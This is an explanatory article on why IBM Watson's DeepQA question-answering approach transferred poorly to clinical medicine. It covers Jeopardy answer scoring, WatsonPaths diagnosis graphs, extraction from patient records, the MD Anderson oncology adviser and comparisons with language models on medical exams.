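# Technical limits of IBM Watson's DeepQA approach in clinical medicine

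## How DeepQA answered quiz questions and what it depended on

DeepQA is the question-answering architecture behind Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM and several hospitals then tried to adapt it to answer medical questions, read patient records and recommend cancer treatments, but the technology transferred poorly. Steve Lohr's New York Times article *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021) reports that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shut down its Watson-based Oncology Expert Advisor in 2016, after four years and $62 million. By 2021 IBM had also shelved Watson for Oncology, a treatment adviser it had developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center.

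IBM built DeepQA for a narrow job, playing *Jeopardy!*. Each clue is a statement with something missing, which the first contestant to buzz in must supply. A wrong answer costs money, and players have about three seconds to decide whether to risk one. Most clues are factoid questions, whose answer is a short phrase, usually a name, that some document states outright. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM's existing question-answering system got 13% right when the team tried it on 500 old clues. The team spent the next three years on a replacement.

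### From clue to candidate answers

One of their own examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Nixon.

DeepQA first analyzes the question. Parsers work out the clue's grammar and look for its focus, the part that can be replaced with the answer to make the clue a plain statement. Here the focus is "he". They also look for a word that gives the type of answer, such as a maneuver, a country or a film. In this clue the only such word is again "he", which shows only that the answer is male. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues counted 2,500 different type words, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample. That ruled out building a database by hand for each type. Looking answers up in existing databases worked for fewer than 2% of clues, so Watson had to get nearly all its answers from text.

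The system next turns the content words of the clue into queries and runs them through several search engines. Watson had no web access during play, so it searched stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. *Finding needles in the haystack* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues) reports that document search returned the 50 best long documents and five short ones, and passage search added 20 passages of a sentence or two. The system takes candidate answers from these results, mostly document titles and phrases that carry a hyperlink in the source. One passage for this clue reads "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", which makes both men candidates. A typical clue produced several hundred candidates, and a first filter that needed little computation passed about 100 of them on to closer scoring.

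Watson then searches again for each surviving candidate, with the candidate as a required word, to find passages that mention Nixon (or Ford) together with the terms of the clue. This step is called evidence retrieval, and scorers then evaluate the passages it returns. DeepQA used more than 100 techniques, of which more than 50 scored evidence. One scorer counts the words that the clue and passage share, giving rare words more weight. Another measures the longest stretch of similar text, such as the date. Ford does as well as Nixon on both because the same sentence contains both names. A third scorer compares grammatical structure and favors Nixon, because the clue is about the person who received the pardon and the passage gives Nixon that role. Other scorers check dates or geography. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the date scorer eliminated Thoreau,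 who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

### Merging the scores into a confidence

Nobody could set the relative importance of so many scores by hand. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, describe how the team learned it from old clues instead. Each pairing of a clue with one candidate answer becomes a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_M$, called features, and a logistic regression turns the list into a value between 0 and 1:

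$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_0 - \sum_m \beta_m x_m}}$$

The $\beta_m$ are the weights, one for each feature, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Training finds the weights that best separate right candidates from wrong ones on clues with known answers. Those answers are the ground truth, which for Watson was an answer key that people had made by hand. $f(x)$ is the confidence, the system's estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct.

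The numbers in the following table are invented, with four features in place of Watson's 550 and a constant of −6.

| Candidate | Shared words (weight 2) | Matching phrase (weight 1) | Grammatical role (weight 4) | Is a man (weight 2) | Weighted sum − 6 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Ford | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Watergate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −4.7 | 0.01 |

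Without the grammatical-role column, Nixon and Ford would tie. DeepQA has to learn the large weight on that column by training on many past clues in which the candidate with the right role was the right answer.

The three confidences add up to more than 1 because the formula treats each candidate separately, so such figures are not shares of a single probability. *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012), a set of slides by IBM's chief medical scientist for care delivery, includes a sample list of diagnoses for a painful red eye whose confidences also add up to more than 100%: uveitis 91%, iritis 48% and keratitis 29%.

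DeepQA merged and ranked candidate answers in seven phases. One phase kept only the 100 best candidates, another pooled the evidence for different names of the same thing ("J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy"), and a later one compared the top five again. Watson then buzzed in only if its confidence in the top answer exceeded a threshold.

### How accurate it was

The results that IBM and the hospitals later published repeatedly use three measures, called precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the items a system returns that are correct. Recall is the share of the items it should have returned that it found. If a document names ten drugs and a program lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) \approx 0.67$, and it drops sharply if either one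 is low.

Watson could raise its precision by answering only when its confidence was high. In 2010 Ferrucci and colleagues reported about 85% precision when the system answered the 70% of clues on which it was most confident, or correct answers to roughly 60% of all clues. Ken Jennings, the show's most successful player at the time, buzzed in first on 62% of clues during his winning streak and answered 92% of those correctly. Quiz players can pass on a hard clue without penalty, but a doctor cannot pass on a difficult patient, and difficult patients are the ones for whom advice is most valuable.

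In these papers, accuracy means precision when the system has to answer every question. Gondek and colleagues report that their refinements added 4.5 percentage points of accuracy over a single round of logistic regression, but they don't give an absolute figure. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the full system correctly answered 71.1% of 3,508 clues it had never seen. With every evidence scorer switched off, it still answered 50.0% correctly, so search and candidate generation alone accounted for much of its accuracy.

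### Four assumptions

Watson took its answers from retrieved text, so if search did not find the right phrase, no later stage could supply it. Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested 3,344 unseen clues, excluding special types such as rhyming puzzles, and found the right answer among the candidates for 87.17% of them. Watson had therefore missed about one clue in eight before scoring began. That was tolerable for *Jeopardy!*, because its answers are things people write articles about. *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, by Chu-Carroll and Fan, reports that 94.7% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia pages. Older systems had tried to translate a question into formal logic and derive the answer from known facts, but the Watson team mostly avoided this because the translation had proved too unreliable. Watson could split some clues into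 parts and answer them in turn, an idea IBM later extended to patient scenarios in a research system named WatsonPaths. Otherwise, it had little ability to reach a conclusion that no text stated.

DeepQA also depended on clues being short and self-contained. A clue is a sentence or two, and most of its words help to find the answer, so Watson did not have to work out which facts mattered before it started searching. For a clue about a Depression-era grifter film with Robert Redford and Paul Newman, the search query was little more than those words, with double weight on the actors' names. A patient's record is long and scattered, and much of it is irrelevant to the decision at hand.

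DeepQA also depended on each question having a single right answer. The training data labelled every candidate answer either correct or incorrect, at a ratio of about 94 incorrect to one correct, and accuracy counted only the candidate in first place. Those labels suit factual quiz questions, but if two oncologists can defend different treatments for the same patient, labelling one treatment "incorrect" reflects whose opinion went into the answer key. Brown and colleagues recognized part of this problem, noting that a right answer in second or third place was worth little on the show but could be extremely valuable in applications that give the user a list.

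The fourth assumption was that a large archive of solved questions existed. Gondek and colleagues trained on about 25,000 clues, which yielded 5.7 million pairs of clue and candidate answer, or some 230 candidates per clue. The show's writers had produced both the clues and the answers over decades of broadcasting. For rare kinds of clue, the team used fewer features to avoid fitting noise, aiming for roughly one feature for every ten training questions. At that ratio, the full set of 550 features would need about 5,500 solved questions. Medicine had no comparable archive of treatment decisions with agreed answers, and cancer specialists had to supply the training for Watson for Oncology themselves.

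IBM had some evidence that DeepQA could be adapted to new material. In 2008 the team and Carnegie Mellon University tried it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research evaluation for search and question-answering systems. Unchanged, it got about 35% right, against more than 50% on *Jeopardy!* at the time. After a few weeks of adding components made for TREC and retraining on TREC questions, it passed 60%. In a repeat in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%. Ferrucci and colleagues described this as just one adaptation experiment. TREC questions are also mostly short factoid questions, with answers in a known collection of documents and past questions available for training. All four assumptions therefore still held, even though the style of the questions had changed.

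### IBM's method for entering a new field

*AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012) describes the team's development process as a repeating cycle that can be applied to other subjects. Engineers assemble the current version of the system and train its models on one set of questions, then run it on others, including a "blind" set that no developer has looked at. Experts in the field check the output, because the system may have found a correct answer that is missing from the answer key. Researchers sort the errors by cause, such as a search that missed the right document or a scorer that misjudged a passage. They estimate how much accuracy would rise if they fixed all the errors in each class. If the gain looks worthwhile, they add text or write a new algorithm, keep the change only if the whole system improves, and start again.

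The estimate of possible gain was meant to keep people from working on rare problems. Brown and colleagues describe a clue about *Ivanhoe* that contained both "his" and "her", where Watson could not tell which pronoun referred to the answer. This looked like a general weakness in handling language, but a count showed that such clues were extremely rare, and the team left the problem alone.

Decisions of this kind need a lot of data. Brown and colleagues found that a test set of a few thousand questions could typically detect a difference in accuracy of half a percentage point, but not much less. Removing any single evidence scorer from the finished system changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Watson improved through many small gains, each detectable only on thousands of questions. On a test set of 200, half a percentage point is one question. The experiments also needed a lot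 of computing. Ferrucci and colleagues counted more than 5,500 in three years at about 2,000 processor-hours each, or some 11 million processor-hours in total.

Ferrucci and Brown warned that without sufficient data for training and testing, it is "very hard, if not impossible" to develop general algorithms for a new field. They also wrote that adapting Watson meant inventing new technology for problems without straightforward solutions, and that this research was the most expensive part of the process. They expected its share to shrink as the stock of algorithms grew, but when they wrote this, Watson had succeeded at one task and passed one test of transfer.

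According to Lohr, David Ferrucci, who led the project, was blunter with his business colleagues after the *Jeopardy!* victory. He explained that Watson's engineers had built it to identify word patterns and predict correct answers for a trivia game. He said it was not an all-purpose answer machine and might well fail a second-grade reading comprehension test. His colleagues listened politely, but "it wasn't the marketing message," he recalled. Martin Kohn, the physician behind the 2012 slides, told Lohr that he had recommended starting with something narrow, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, rather than with cancer treatment. Kohn recalled that he was told he didn't understand.

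## Answering medical questions from text

In *Watson*, Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues (2013) planned a clinical adviser that would show doctors a wide range of possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each, and point out missing information. The team first had to train Watson to answer medical questions. They used material from another quiz competition, Doctor's Dilemma, which the American College of Physicians holds for trainee doctors.

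### From Jeopardy! to Doctor's Dilemma

Eliot Siegel, a radiologist who helped prepare Watson for medicine, describes the work in slides published by NIST, the US standards agency. The team had about 5,000 Doctor's Dilemma questions. They loaded Watson with medical texts, including the Merck Manual, journals, textbooks and a collection of treatment guidelines. They then retrained its weights on medical questions with known answers and added components for analyzing questions, generating candidate answers and scoring evidence. The system also drew on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government vocabulary that links different names for the same concept. These links matter because patients and textbooks can use different terms. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) gives the example of a patient's "dry mouth," which a textbook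 calls xerostomia.

One Doctor's Dilemma question asks which gene's mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease in which many growths form in the colon. The answer is APC. The question resembles a *Jeopardy!* clue in everything but its subject. The word "gene" gives the type of answer, the disease has a long, distinctive name that is easy to search for, and many documents state the fact in a single sentence. The question has one right answer, which doesn't depend on a particular patient.

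The team tested Watson's precision on 188 unseen questions. With so few, a score near 50% can easily move seven percentage points either way depending on which questions were chosen.

By then, IBM was also demonstrating Watson on patient cases. In a demonstration that Popular Science covered in 2011, Watson's leading diagnosis changed as it received more clues about a case, from uveitis (an inflammation of the eye) to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence. The ranking responded to new evidence, but a single demonstration can't show how often the diagnosis would be right.

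### Why a patient is a harder question

*WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from the kind of exam medical students take. A 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has progressive renal failure. Her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is 9 g/dL, and her red blood cells are normal in size and color. The task is to identify the problem.

The answer is a deficiency of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells. Getting there takes several steps:

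1. A hemoglobin level of 9 g/dL is low, which indicates anemia.
2. Her red cells are of normal size, so she has the type called normocytic anemia.
3. The kidneys produce erythropoietin, so a patient with failing kidneys may have too little of it.
4. Erythropoietin deficiency causes normocytic anemia, which explains her blood results.

Each of these facts is in textbooks, but probably no single document puts them together for a patient like her. DeepQA was good at finding a sentence that contained the answer, and here there may be no such sentence. The question also doesn't mention erythropoietin, and the passages that share the most words with the question are likely to be about diabetic kidney disease, which she is already known to have.

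Mike Barborak, an engineer on WatsonPaths, said in IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* (2015) that, in an extreme case, someone could give Watson a medical record hundreds of pages long and ask what was wrong with the patient, but that this "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer."

### How WatsonPaths worked

The team asked medical experts to explain how they solved such cases. Many drew a graph that led from signs and symptoms to possible causes, and from those to a conclusion. WatsonPaths builds a similar graph by breaking the case into small factoid questions, which Watson can answer, and combining the answers.

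In another of the team's cases, a 63-year-old man has had a tremor at rest for two years. It began in his left hand and now affects the whole arm. His face is unexpressive and he has difficulty walking. The question is which part of his nervous system is most likely affected. One finds the answer, the substantia nigra deep in the brain, by first recognizing that he has Parkinson's disease.

WatsonPaths first extracts the findings. It analyzes the text with a parser, a medical dictionary and hand-written rules. One rule looks up the normal range of a lab test and converts "9 g/dL" into "low hemoglobin". Machine-learning models trained on cases that medical students annotated then mark the findings, with 71% precision and 65% recall. Each finding becomes a node in the graph, and each node is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the patient has a resting tremor".

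The program then chooses which nodes to pursue, since symptoms and abnormal results are usually more informative than a patient's age or a normal test. It turns the chosen nodes into questions for Watson, guided by a small hand-made chart of how findings, diseases, treatments and parts of the body are related. For this patient, the question was which disease causes the tremor, the unexpressive face and the difficulty in walking. Watson's answers included Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease and cerebellar disease. WatsonPaths adds each answer as a new node and draws an edge to it from the findings. The strength of the edge is Watson's confidence in the answer. Watson returns every answer with a confidence above 0.01 to avoid leaving out the correct disease, since later steps can still rule out the wrong ones.

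WatsonPaths also works backward from the multiple-choice options. For the option "substantia nigra", it can query Watson for the disease in which that region is most likely affected. A matching component identifies one of Watson's answers, "Parkinson disease", as another name for Parkinson's disease and joins the two nodes, which completes a path from the tremor to the option. In an earlier version of the paper, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2014) report that the full graph for this patient had 333 nodes and 444 edges.

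Finally, the program calculates how strongly the findings support each option. Its main rule is called noisy-OR. The rule treats each finding as an independent reason to believe in a disease, and the edge's strength $s_i$ is the probability that this reason is sufficient by itself. The disease is then false only if every reason fails:

$$P(\text{disease}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i)$$

Suppose that resting tremor indicates "Parkinson disease" with strength 0.8 and difficulty in walking indicates it with strength 0.4. The probability that both indications fail is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the belief in the disease is 0.88. If an edge of strength 0.9 leads from "Parkinson disease" to "Parkinson's disease", the second node receives a belief of 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792, a tenth less, although both names refer to the same disease. Real graphs also contain loops and findings that count against a disease, so WatsonPaths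 estimates the final values by random sampling.

The independence assumption is a weakness. Symptoms often occur together because they share a cause, but noisy-OR counts each one as separate evidence, and another supporting finding can never lower the total. Ten findings that each support a disease with a strength of only 0.1 would together give it a belief of 0.65.

The edge strengths were questionable too. The team trained Watson's confidence for these small questions on 1,039 Doctor's Dilemma questions. Each of those has a single best answer, while a WatsonPaths question such as "What causes hypertension?" has many correct answers. In 2014 Lally and colleagues called the quiz data "poorly suited" to judging edge strengths. They used it anyway because writing a complete answer key for the program's own questions took too long, and their partial key gave worse results. To compensate, they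 used 1,000 exam questions to adjust the strengths and to learn how to combine noisy-OR with several other rules.

### What the exam questions showed

The team tested WatsonPaths on 500 unseen questions from two publishers of medical exam practice material, leaving out questions that required looking at an image. Each question described a patient and offered about five possible answers, so guessing would have scored 19.8%. The team compared WatsonPaths with a simple text search, which retrieved passages and counted how often each answer appeared in them, and with the medical version of Watson, which received the whole case as one long question.

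| System | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions | Other 344 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 25.9% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% | 36.6% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 40.7% |

The first two columns are the accuracies that Lally and colleagues published, and the third follows from them by subtraction.

WatsonPaths used the same Watson as a component, so the six-point gain must have come from how it divided cases into small questions and combined the answers, along with the extra training. WatsonPaths did better than Watson alone when one detail ruled out an otherwise likely diagnosis, or when the obvious diagnosis left a second symptom unexplained. Irrelevant details also did less harm, because many of the small questions didn't include them.

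The graph was designed for multistep problems but helped less on them. The gain was about ten points on the diagnosis questions and only about four on the rest, most of which required a diagnosis as an intermediate step toward another answer, such as a treatment or the organism responsible.

WatsonPaths still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though the right answer was always among the options. The tested system didn't have to generate possible diagnoses, which doctors must do. The team expected that adding this step would be straightforward, but these results don't show how well the system would perform with it.

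### Retrieval and causal reasoning

Lally and colleagues point out a deeper problem with noisy-OR. A medical text may correctly state that fever is a finding of Lyme disease, but that doesn't mean a patient with a fever probably has Lyme disease, because many other things cause fever.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

$$P(\text{Lyme} \mid \text{fever}) = \frac{P(\text{fever} \mid \text{Lyme}) \times P(\text{Lyme})}{P(\text{fever})}$$

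The left side is the probability that a patient with a fever has Lyme disease, which is what the doctor wants to know. The first term on the right is the probability that a patient with Lyme disease has a fever, which is closer to what a textbook describes. To calculate the first from the second, a system also needs data on how common the disease and the fever are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people visit a clinic and 50 of them have Lyme disease. Fever affects 30 of those 50 people (60%) and 995 of the other 9,950 (10%). Only 30 of the 1,025 people with a fever, or 2.9%, have Lyme disease.

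Suppose a ring-shaped rash affects 70% of the people with Lyme disease, which is 35 people, but only 0.1% of the others, which is about 10. Of the about 45 people with the rash, 35 have Lyme disease, or 78%.

"Lyme disease causes fever" and "Lyme disease causes a ring-shaped rash" are both true and look almost the same to a program that matches text, but fever is very weak evidence for the diagnosis and the rash is strong evidence. If Watson named Lyme disease as a cause of fever with a confidence of 0.6, noisy-OR would give the disease 60% confidence from fever alone, about twenty times too much in this example. DeepQA gives rare words more weight, which would help a little because unusual symptoms often have unusual names, but a word's frequency in textbooks is a poor guide to how often patients have the symptom.

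The team tried to fix this with a causal version, in which belief flows from diseases to the findings they cause. One form of it scores a diagnosis by estimating, for each finding, the probability that the disease explains it or that it is unexplained or irrelevant, and then multiplying these probabilities. A diagnosis that accounts for only one of five symptoms therefore scores badly, however well it fits that one.

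The causal reasoning produced no detectable improvement in accuracy. Lally and colleagues expected it to help only once the rest of the system was more precise, and they thought the biggest gains would come from improving Watson's answers to the small questions. Another reason may be that the product they describe has no term for how common each disease is, so it would correct only part of the error in the Lyme example.

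WatsonPaths was also poorly equipped to reason about events, because every statement in its graph had to be either true or false. For example, "the patient took the drug" and "the patient has a rash" are both true whether the drug came before the rash and may have caused it, or came after and may have been the treatment. The team wrote that explicit reasoning about events and the relations between them would need a major extension, but they doubted that reasoning about time was necessary to do well on the US medical licensing exam.

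Doctors also read research differently from a system that matches passages. Mark Kris, the oncologist who led Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said in 2019 that the information doctors use from an article to change their care "may not be the major point of the study", according to BigDATAwire's *Why AI Has Yet to Deliver on Promises in Healthcare* (2021). An oncologist might read a trial of a new drug and act on a side effect that appeared only in older patients. A system looking for the best match to "treatment for lung cancer" would more likely pick out the trial's main result.

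The amount of text supporting a treatment can also be misleading, because just after new results favor a different treatment, nearly everything in the library still supports the old one. Kris recalled in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* that a presentation at one cancer conference changed the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer within a week.

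### Wrong inference or weak components?

One explanation for these results is that WatsonPaths used the wrong kind of inference, treating an association in text as evidence about a patient. Another is that its components made too many errors for any method of inference to work well.

The failure of the causal version favors the second explanation, because replacing the inference rule should have made some visible difference if the rule had been the main obstacle. But better inference did help WatsonPaths improve on Watson, with the same underlying question-answering system.

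Later work suggests that causal inference can improve diagnosis when it has good numerical data. In *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020), Richens, Lee and Johri compared two ways of ranking diseases using the same model of diseases and symptoms. The standard method ranked diseases by their probability given the symptoms, while the causal method ranked them by how many of the symptoms would be expected to disappear if a doctor cured the disease. On written cases, the standard method placed in the top 48% of a group of 44 doctors and the causal method in the top 25%.

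Even a program that uses ordinary probabilities can diagnose accurately. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* reports that MidasMed, a diagnostic program based on Bayes' rule, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 93% of cases. The paper compares this with 75% for physicians, a figure from earlier work.

These systems reasoned with estimates of how likely diseases and symptoms are. WatsonPaths instead used Watson's confidence scores, which came from training on quiz questions to predict whether an answer was correct. The weak-components explanation therefore looks closer to the truth, but even a perfectly accurate answer to "Which diseases cause fever?" wouldn't have included the likelihood estimates needed for diagnosis.

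### What language models changed

Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, are strong evidence that a system can learn to diagnose from text, at least on exams. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* reports that R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, answered 93 of 100 multiple-choice medical questions correctly. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, a version of Google's Gemini scored 81.8% on more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions from professional exams in fields such as cardiology and endocrinology, and 83.6% with additional software around it. WatsonPaths scored 48.0%. The questions were different, so the size of the gap is only approximate, but it's too large for the difference in questions to explain.

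Scores are much lower when a model has to name the diagnosis itself. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) compared each model's top diagnosis with a reference answer on MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The best of nine models, Claude Sonnet 5, got 60.3% right. On a harder set called DiagnosisArena, the models scored between 4.6% and 28.4%, partly because the marking is strict. One reference answer is "FH-deficient uterine leiomyoma", a rare genetic form of a common benign tumor, and a model that named only the common tumor would get no credit.

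The Gemini-based system showed a similar drop. It scored 83.6% on the multiple-choice exams, but its first diagnosis was correct in only 46.1% of 2,000 real cases in which people had described their own symptoms.

Text therefore contains enough medical knowledge for a system to do very well on the kind of exam on which WatsonPaths did poorly. DeepQA was limited by how it used the text, because it depended on matching passages, whereas a language model learns from all its text at once and can combine facts that no single passage puts together. High exam scores don't show whether a model reasons causally or has learned patterns that usually give the same answer. Exam questions also leave out some of the doctor's work, because the question writer has already reviewed everything known about the patient and picked out the few findings that matter.

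## Reading a patient's record

The findings that matter in a hospital record are scattered through years of test results, prescriptions and clinical notes (the free text that doctors and nurses write about a patient), and no question writer has picked them out.

IBM's developers saw the difficulty in 2011, when they reviewed the much-praised record system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). It held nearly all patient information electronically, going back more than 15 years. According to the slides from NIST, the developers were surprised by how primitive the system was. Doctors couldn't search a patient's record for a word such as "rash".

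### How notes differ from textbooks

Most of the information in the VA's records was free text. Doctors abbreviated inconsistently, misspelled words and pasted in lab results, radiology reports and parts of other notes. The pasting is a particular problem for a system that looks for supporting text, because repetition within a record is weaker evidence than repetition across independent documents. A claim such as "Ford pardoned Nixon" is almost certainly true if it appears in twenty independent documents, but a diagnosis of pneumonia that appears in twenty notes may have been copied from the first into the other nineteen.

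Records do contain a summary of sorts, called the problem list, where doctors enter the conditions that need attention. But according to the slides, nobody is in charge of the list. Any doctor can add a problem, few delete one that has gone away, and the entries often contradict each other.

Facts about a patient also go out of date. A textbook's description of pneumonia stays valid for years, but a patient's pneumonia may be over in weeks. A program therefore has to track how symptoms change, and the record it reads may be incomplete if the patient has also visited other hospitals.

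### One line of a note

Consider an invented line from a cancer patient's record:

> Pt with MS, no fever or rash since stopping carboplatin 3/12.

Lally and colleagues describe how WatsonPaths would analyze a sentence like "Pt with MS". After parsing the grammar, which is harder when a note has no main verb, the program looks up each term in a medical dictionary. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate (a painkiller). "Pt with" suggests a disease, but nothing in the line shows which one.

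Hand-written rules then detect negation by finding the word "no" and determining how much of the text it applies to. The system can wrongly record that the patient has a rash if the rules apply "no" to too little of the text, or that the patient never stopped taking carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, if they apply it to too much.

Next, a learned model tags each stretch of text as a finding, disease, test, treatment, demographic detail, negation or qualifier. It relies mainly on the word itself and the two words on either side. A second model links qualifiers and negations to findings, but only within a single sentence. It should link "3/12" to carboplatin and not to the rash. Even if it does, its only label for the link means "is an attribute of", which doesn't distinguish a treatment's start date from its end date. The date itself could also be March 12 or March 2012.

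Suppose the program has to make five such decisions about this line and gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole line right only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. Lally and colleagues expected this "compounding of errors" from rules alone, so they added the learned models. With those models, WatsonPaths had an F1 of about 68% (calculated from the precision and recall given earlier) on exam cases, which editors had already cleaned up.

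### Rebuilding the problem list

IBM's researchers also tried to generate problem lists from real records. *Automated Problem List Generation from Electronic Medical Records in IBM Watson* (Devarakonda and Tsou, 2015) used 199 records from Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital system. Two medical students wrote a problem list for each record, and a more senior reviewer settled their differences. The researchers trained the program on 159 of the records and tested it on the other 40.

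The method broadly resembled DeepQA. The program first collected the disorders mentioned anywhere in a patient's record as candidate problems, an average of 135 per patient. These included more than 90% of the real problems, but fewer than 10% of the candidates were real problems. A learned model then scored the candidates and kept about nine.

Some of the best evidence came from outside the wording of the notes, such as how often doctors diagnosed a problem in general and whether the patient was taking a drug that treats it. The program could match drug names reliably because they are fairly standard. Lab tests and procedures added nothing, partly because hospitals often use their own abbreviations for them. Where a term appeared also mattered. "Diabetes mellitus" under a doctor's assessment and plan probably describes the patient, but under family history it may describe the patient's mother.

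The finished lists had 70% recall and 67% precision. A more lenient threshold raised recall to 80% but lowered precision to 53%, so nearly half the entries were wrong. Devarakonda and Tsou traced errors to negation, abbreviations, pasted text and incomplete sentences. The program also missed diseases that the symptoms implied but no doctor had diagnosed. Lower back pain was difficult because the medication list usually has no drug to confirm it.

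Doctors nevertheless found a later version useful. In *Physicians Assessment of IBM Watson Generated Problem List* (Devarakonda, Mehta and colleagues, 2016), six of the ten invited Cleveland Clinic doctors completed 27 assessments of 15 patients' records. Each doctor wrote a problem list before seeing Watson's, then rated the usefulness of both lists and the one already in the record on a scale of 1 to 10. The doctors' own lists averaged 8.4, Watson's 7.4 and the existing ones 5.8. In 24 of the 27 assessments, Watson found at least one problem that the doctor had missed and then rated important or very important.

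The study was small, and the doctors knew which list was Watson's. The ground truth consisted of the problems the doctors had listed, plus any problems Watson found that they rated important, so a problem that both the doctors and Watson missed didn't count as an error. By this measure Watson's F1 was 74%. Even so, a program can read a long record without getting tired, and it can help a doctor do so without being right every time.

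The doctors liked Watson's list least when it contained many temporary or resolved problems. Watson had found real conditions in the notes but did not detect that they were over.

### Facts that depend on time

The Oncology Expert Advisor at MD Anderson had a harder task, because it was supposed to recommend cancer treatments based on what it read. Its developers established ground truth for about 1,000 patients. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* (2019) reports their results separately for facts that depend on time and facts that don't.

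| System | Text | What it had to find | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WatsonPaths | Exam cases | Findings, with their negations and qualifiers | 68% |
| Watson problem list, 2015 | Hospital records | Medical problems needing care | 69% |
| Oncology Expert Advisor | Hospital records | Facts such as the diagnosis | 90–96% |
| Oncology Expert Advisor | Hospital records | Time-dependent facts such as treatment history | 63–65% |

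The adviser did better on diagnoses in real records than WatsonPaths did on tidy exam questions, but the tasks were different. WatsonPaths had to mark every finding in a text that might mention each one only once. A cancer patient's diagnosis probably appears in dozens of notes, so a program that misses it in one can pick it up in another. Repetition helps much less with a treatment history, where the program has to date each event correctly and reconcile notes that disagree.

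A treatment adviser needs that history. Suppose a lung cancer patient's notes mention carboplatin. The patient may have finished the drug two years ago with good results, the cancer may have kept growing during treatment, or a doctor may have planned the drug and never given it. All three records contain the same word, but the next treatment could be different in each case. Yao, Goldner and colleagues point out in *Systemic Anticancer Therapy Timelines Extraction From Electronic Medical Records Text* that the order of cancer drugs matters much more than whether a patient received each one, because toxic effects accumulate.

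The Oncology Expert Advisor scored far better on its recommendations than on reading treatment histories. It suggested approved therapies with 99.9% recall and 88% precision, and it matched patients to clinical trials with 97.9% recall and 96.9% precision. These figures come from "constructed patient profiles" made from past patients' data. If the profiles were accurate, the scores measure only the last step, from a correct summary to a list of suitable treatments. If the system was instead working from treatment histories with an F1 below 65%, it's hard to see how it missed only one suitable therapy in a thousand, unless most of the choices didn't depend on those histories. In either case, the 99.9% recall doesn't show that the system could reliably turn raw notes into advice.

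### Bad records or weak technology?

Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, blamed the difficulty of the records. According to Scientific American, she said getting a machine to read them had proved much harder than anyone expected. Her team spent many hours dealing with acronyms, shorthand, human errors and differences in writing style.

Neil Mehta, a Cleveland Clinic physician who worked on both WatsonPaths and the Watson records assistant, had the same problem. The assistant was meant to distill a record into something that doctors, and Watson itself, could use, but in 2015 he told IEEE Spectrum, "We are not there yet." Mike Barborak's remark about records hundreds of pages long suggests that the system's design was also part of the problem, because DeepQA needed a short question.

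Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal who was not part of these projects, said that AI systems in general couldn't understand ambiguity in medical documents and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice, as Strickland (2019) reports in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*. In the invented note, "No fever or rash since stopping carboplatin" is such a clue. It suggests that the patient had one or both while taking the drug, and that this may be why the treatment stopped. A program could interpret the negation correctly and still miss that implication.

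A shortage of labelled notes made these problems harder to fix. *EHR Question Answering and Timeline Generation*, Szolovits and Raghavan's proposal for joint research by MIT and IBM that began in 2018, describes a "dire need" for large annotated collections, without which researchers couldn't train models. IBM had about 25,000 solved clues for *Jeopardy!*, but it began its work on problem lists with 199 records, and two students and a reviewer had to label each one.

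IBM denied that the end of the MD Anderson project showed a failure of its technology. Press criticism drew heavily on a University of Texas audit, which Louisa Roberts of IBM Watson Health told BioWorld "was not an assessment of the technology". McCallion (2017) reports in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* that the auditors also warned against reading their results as an opinion on what the system could do. IBM called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have put the adviser into use.

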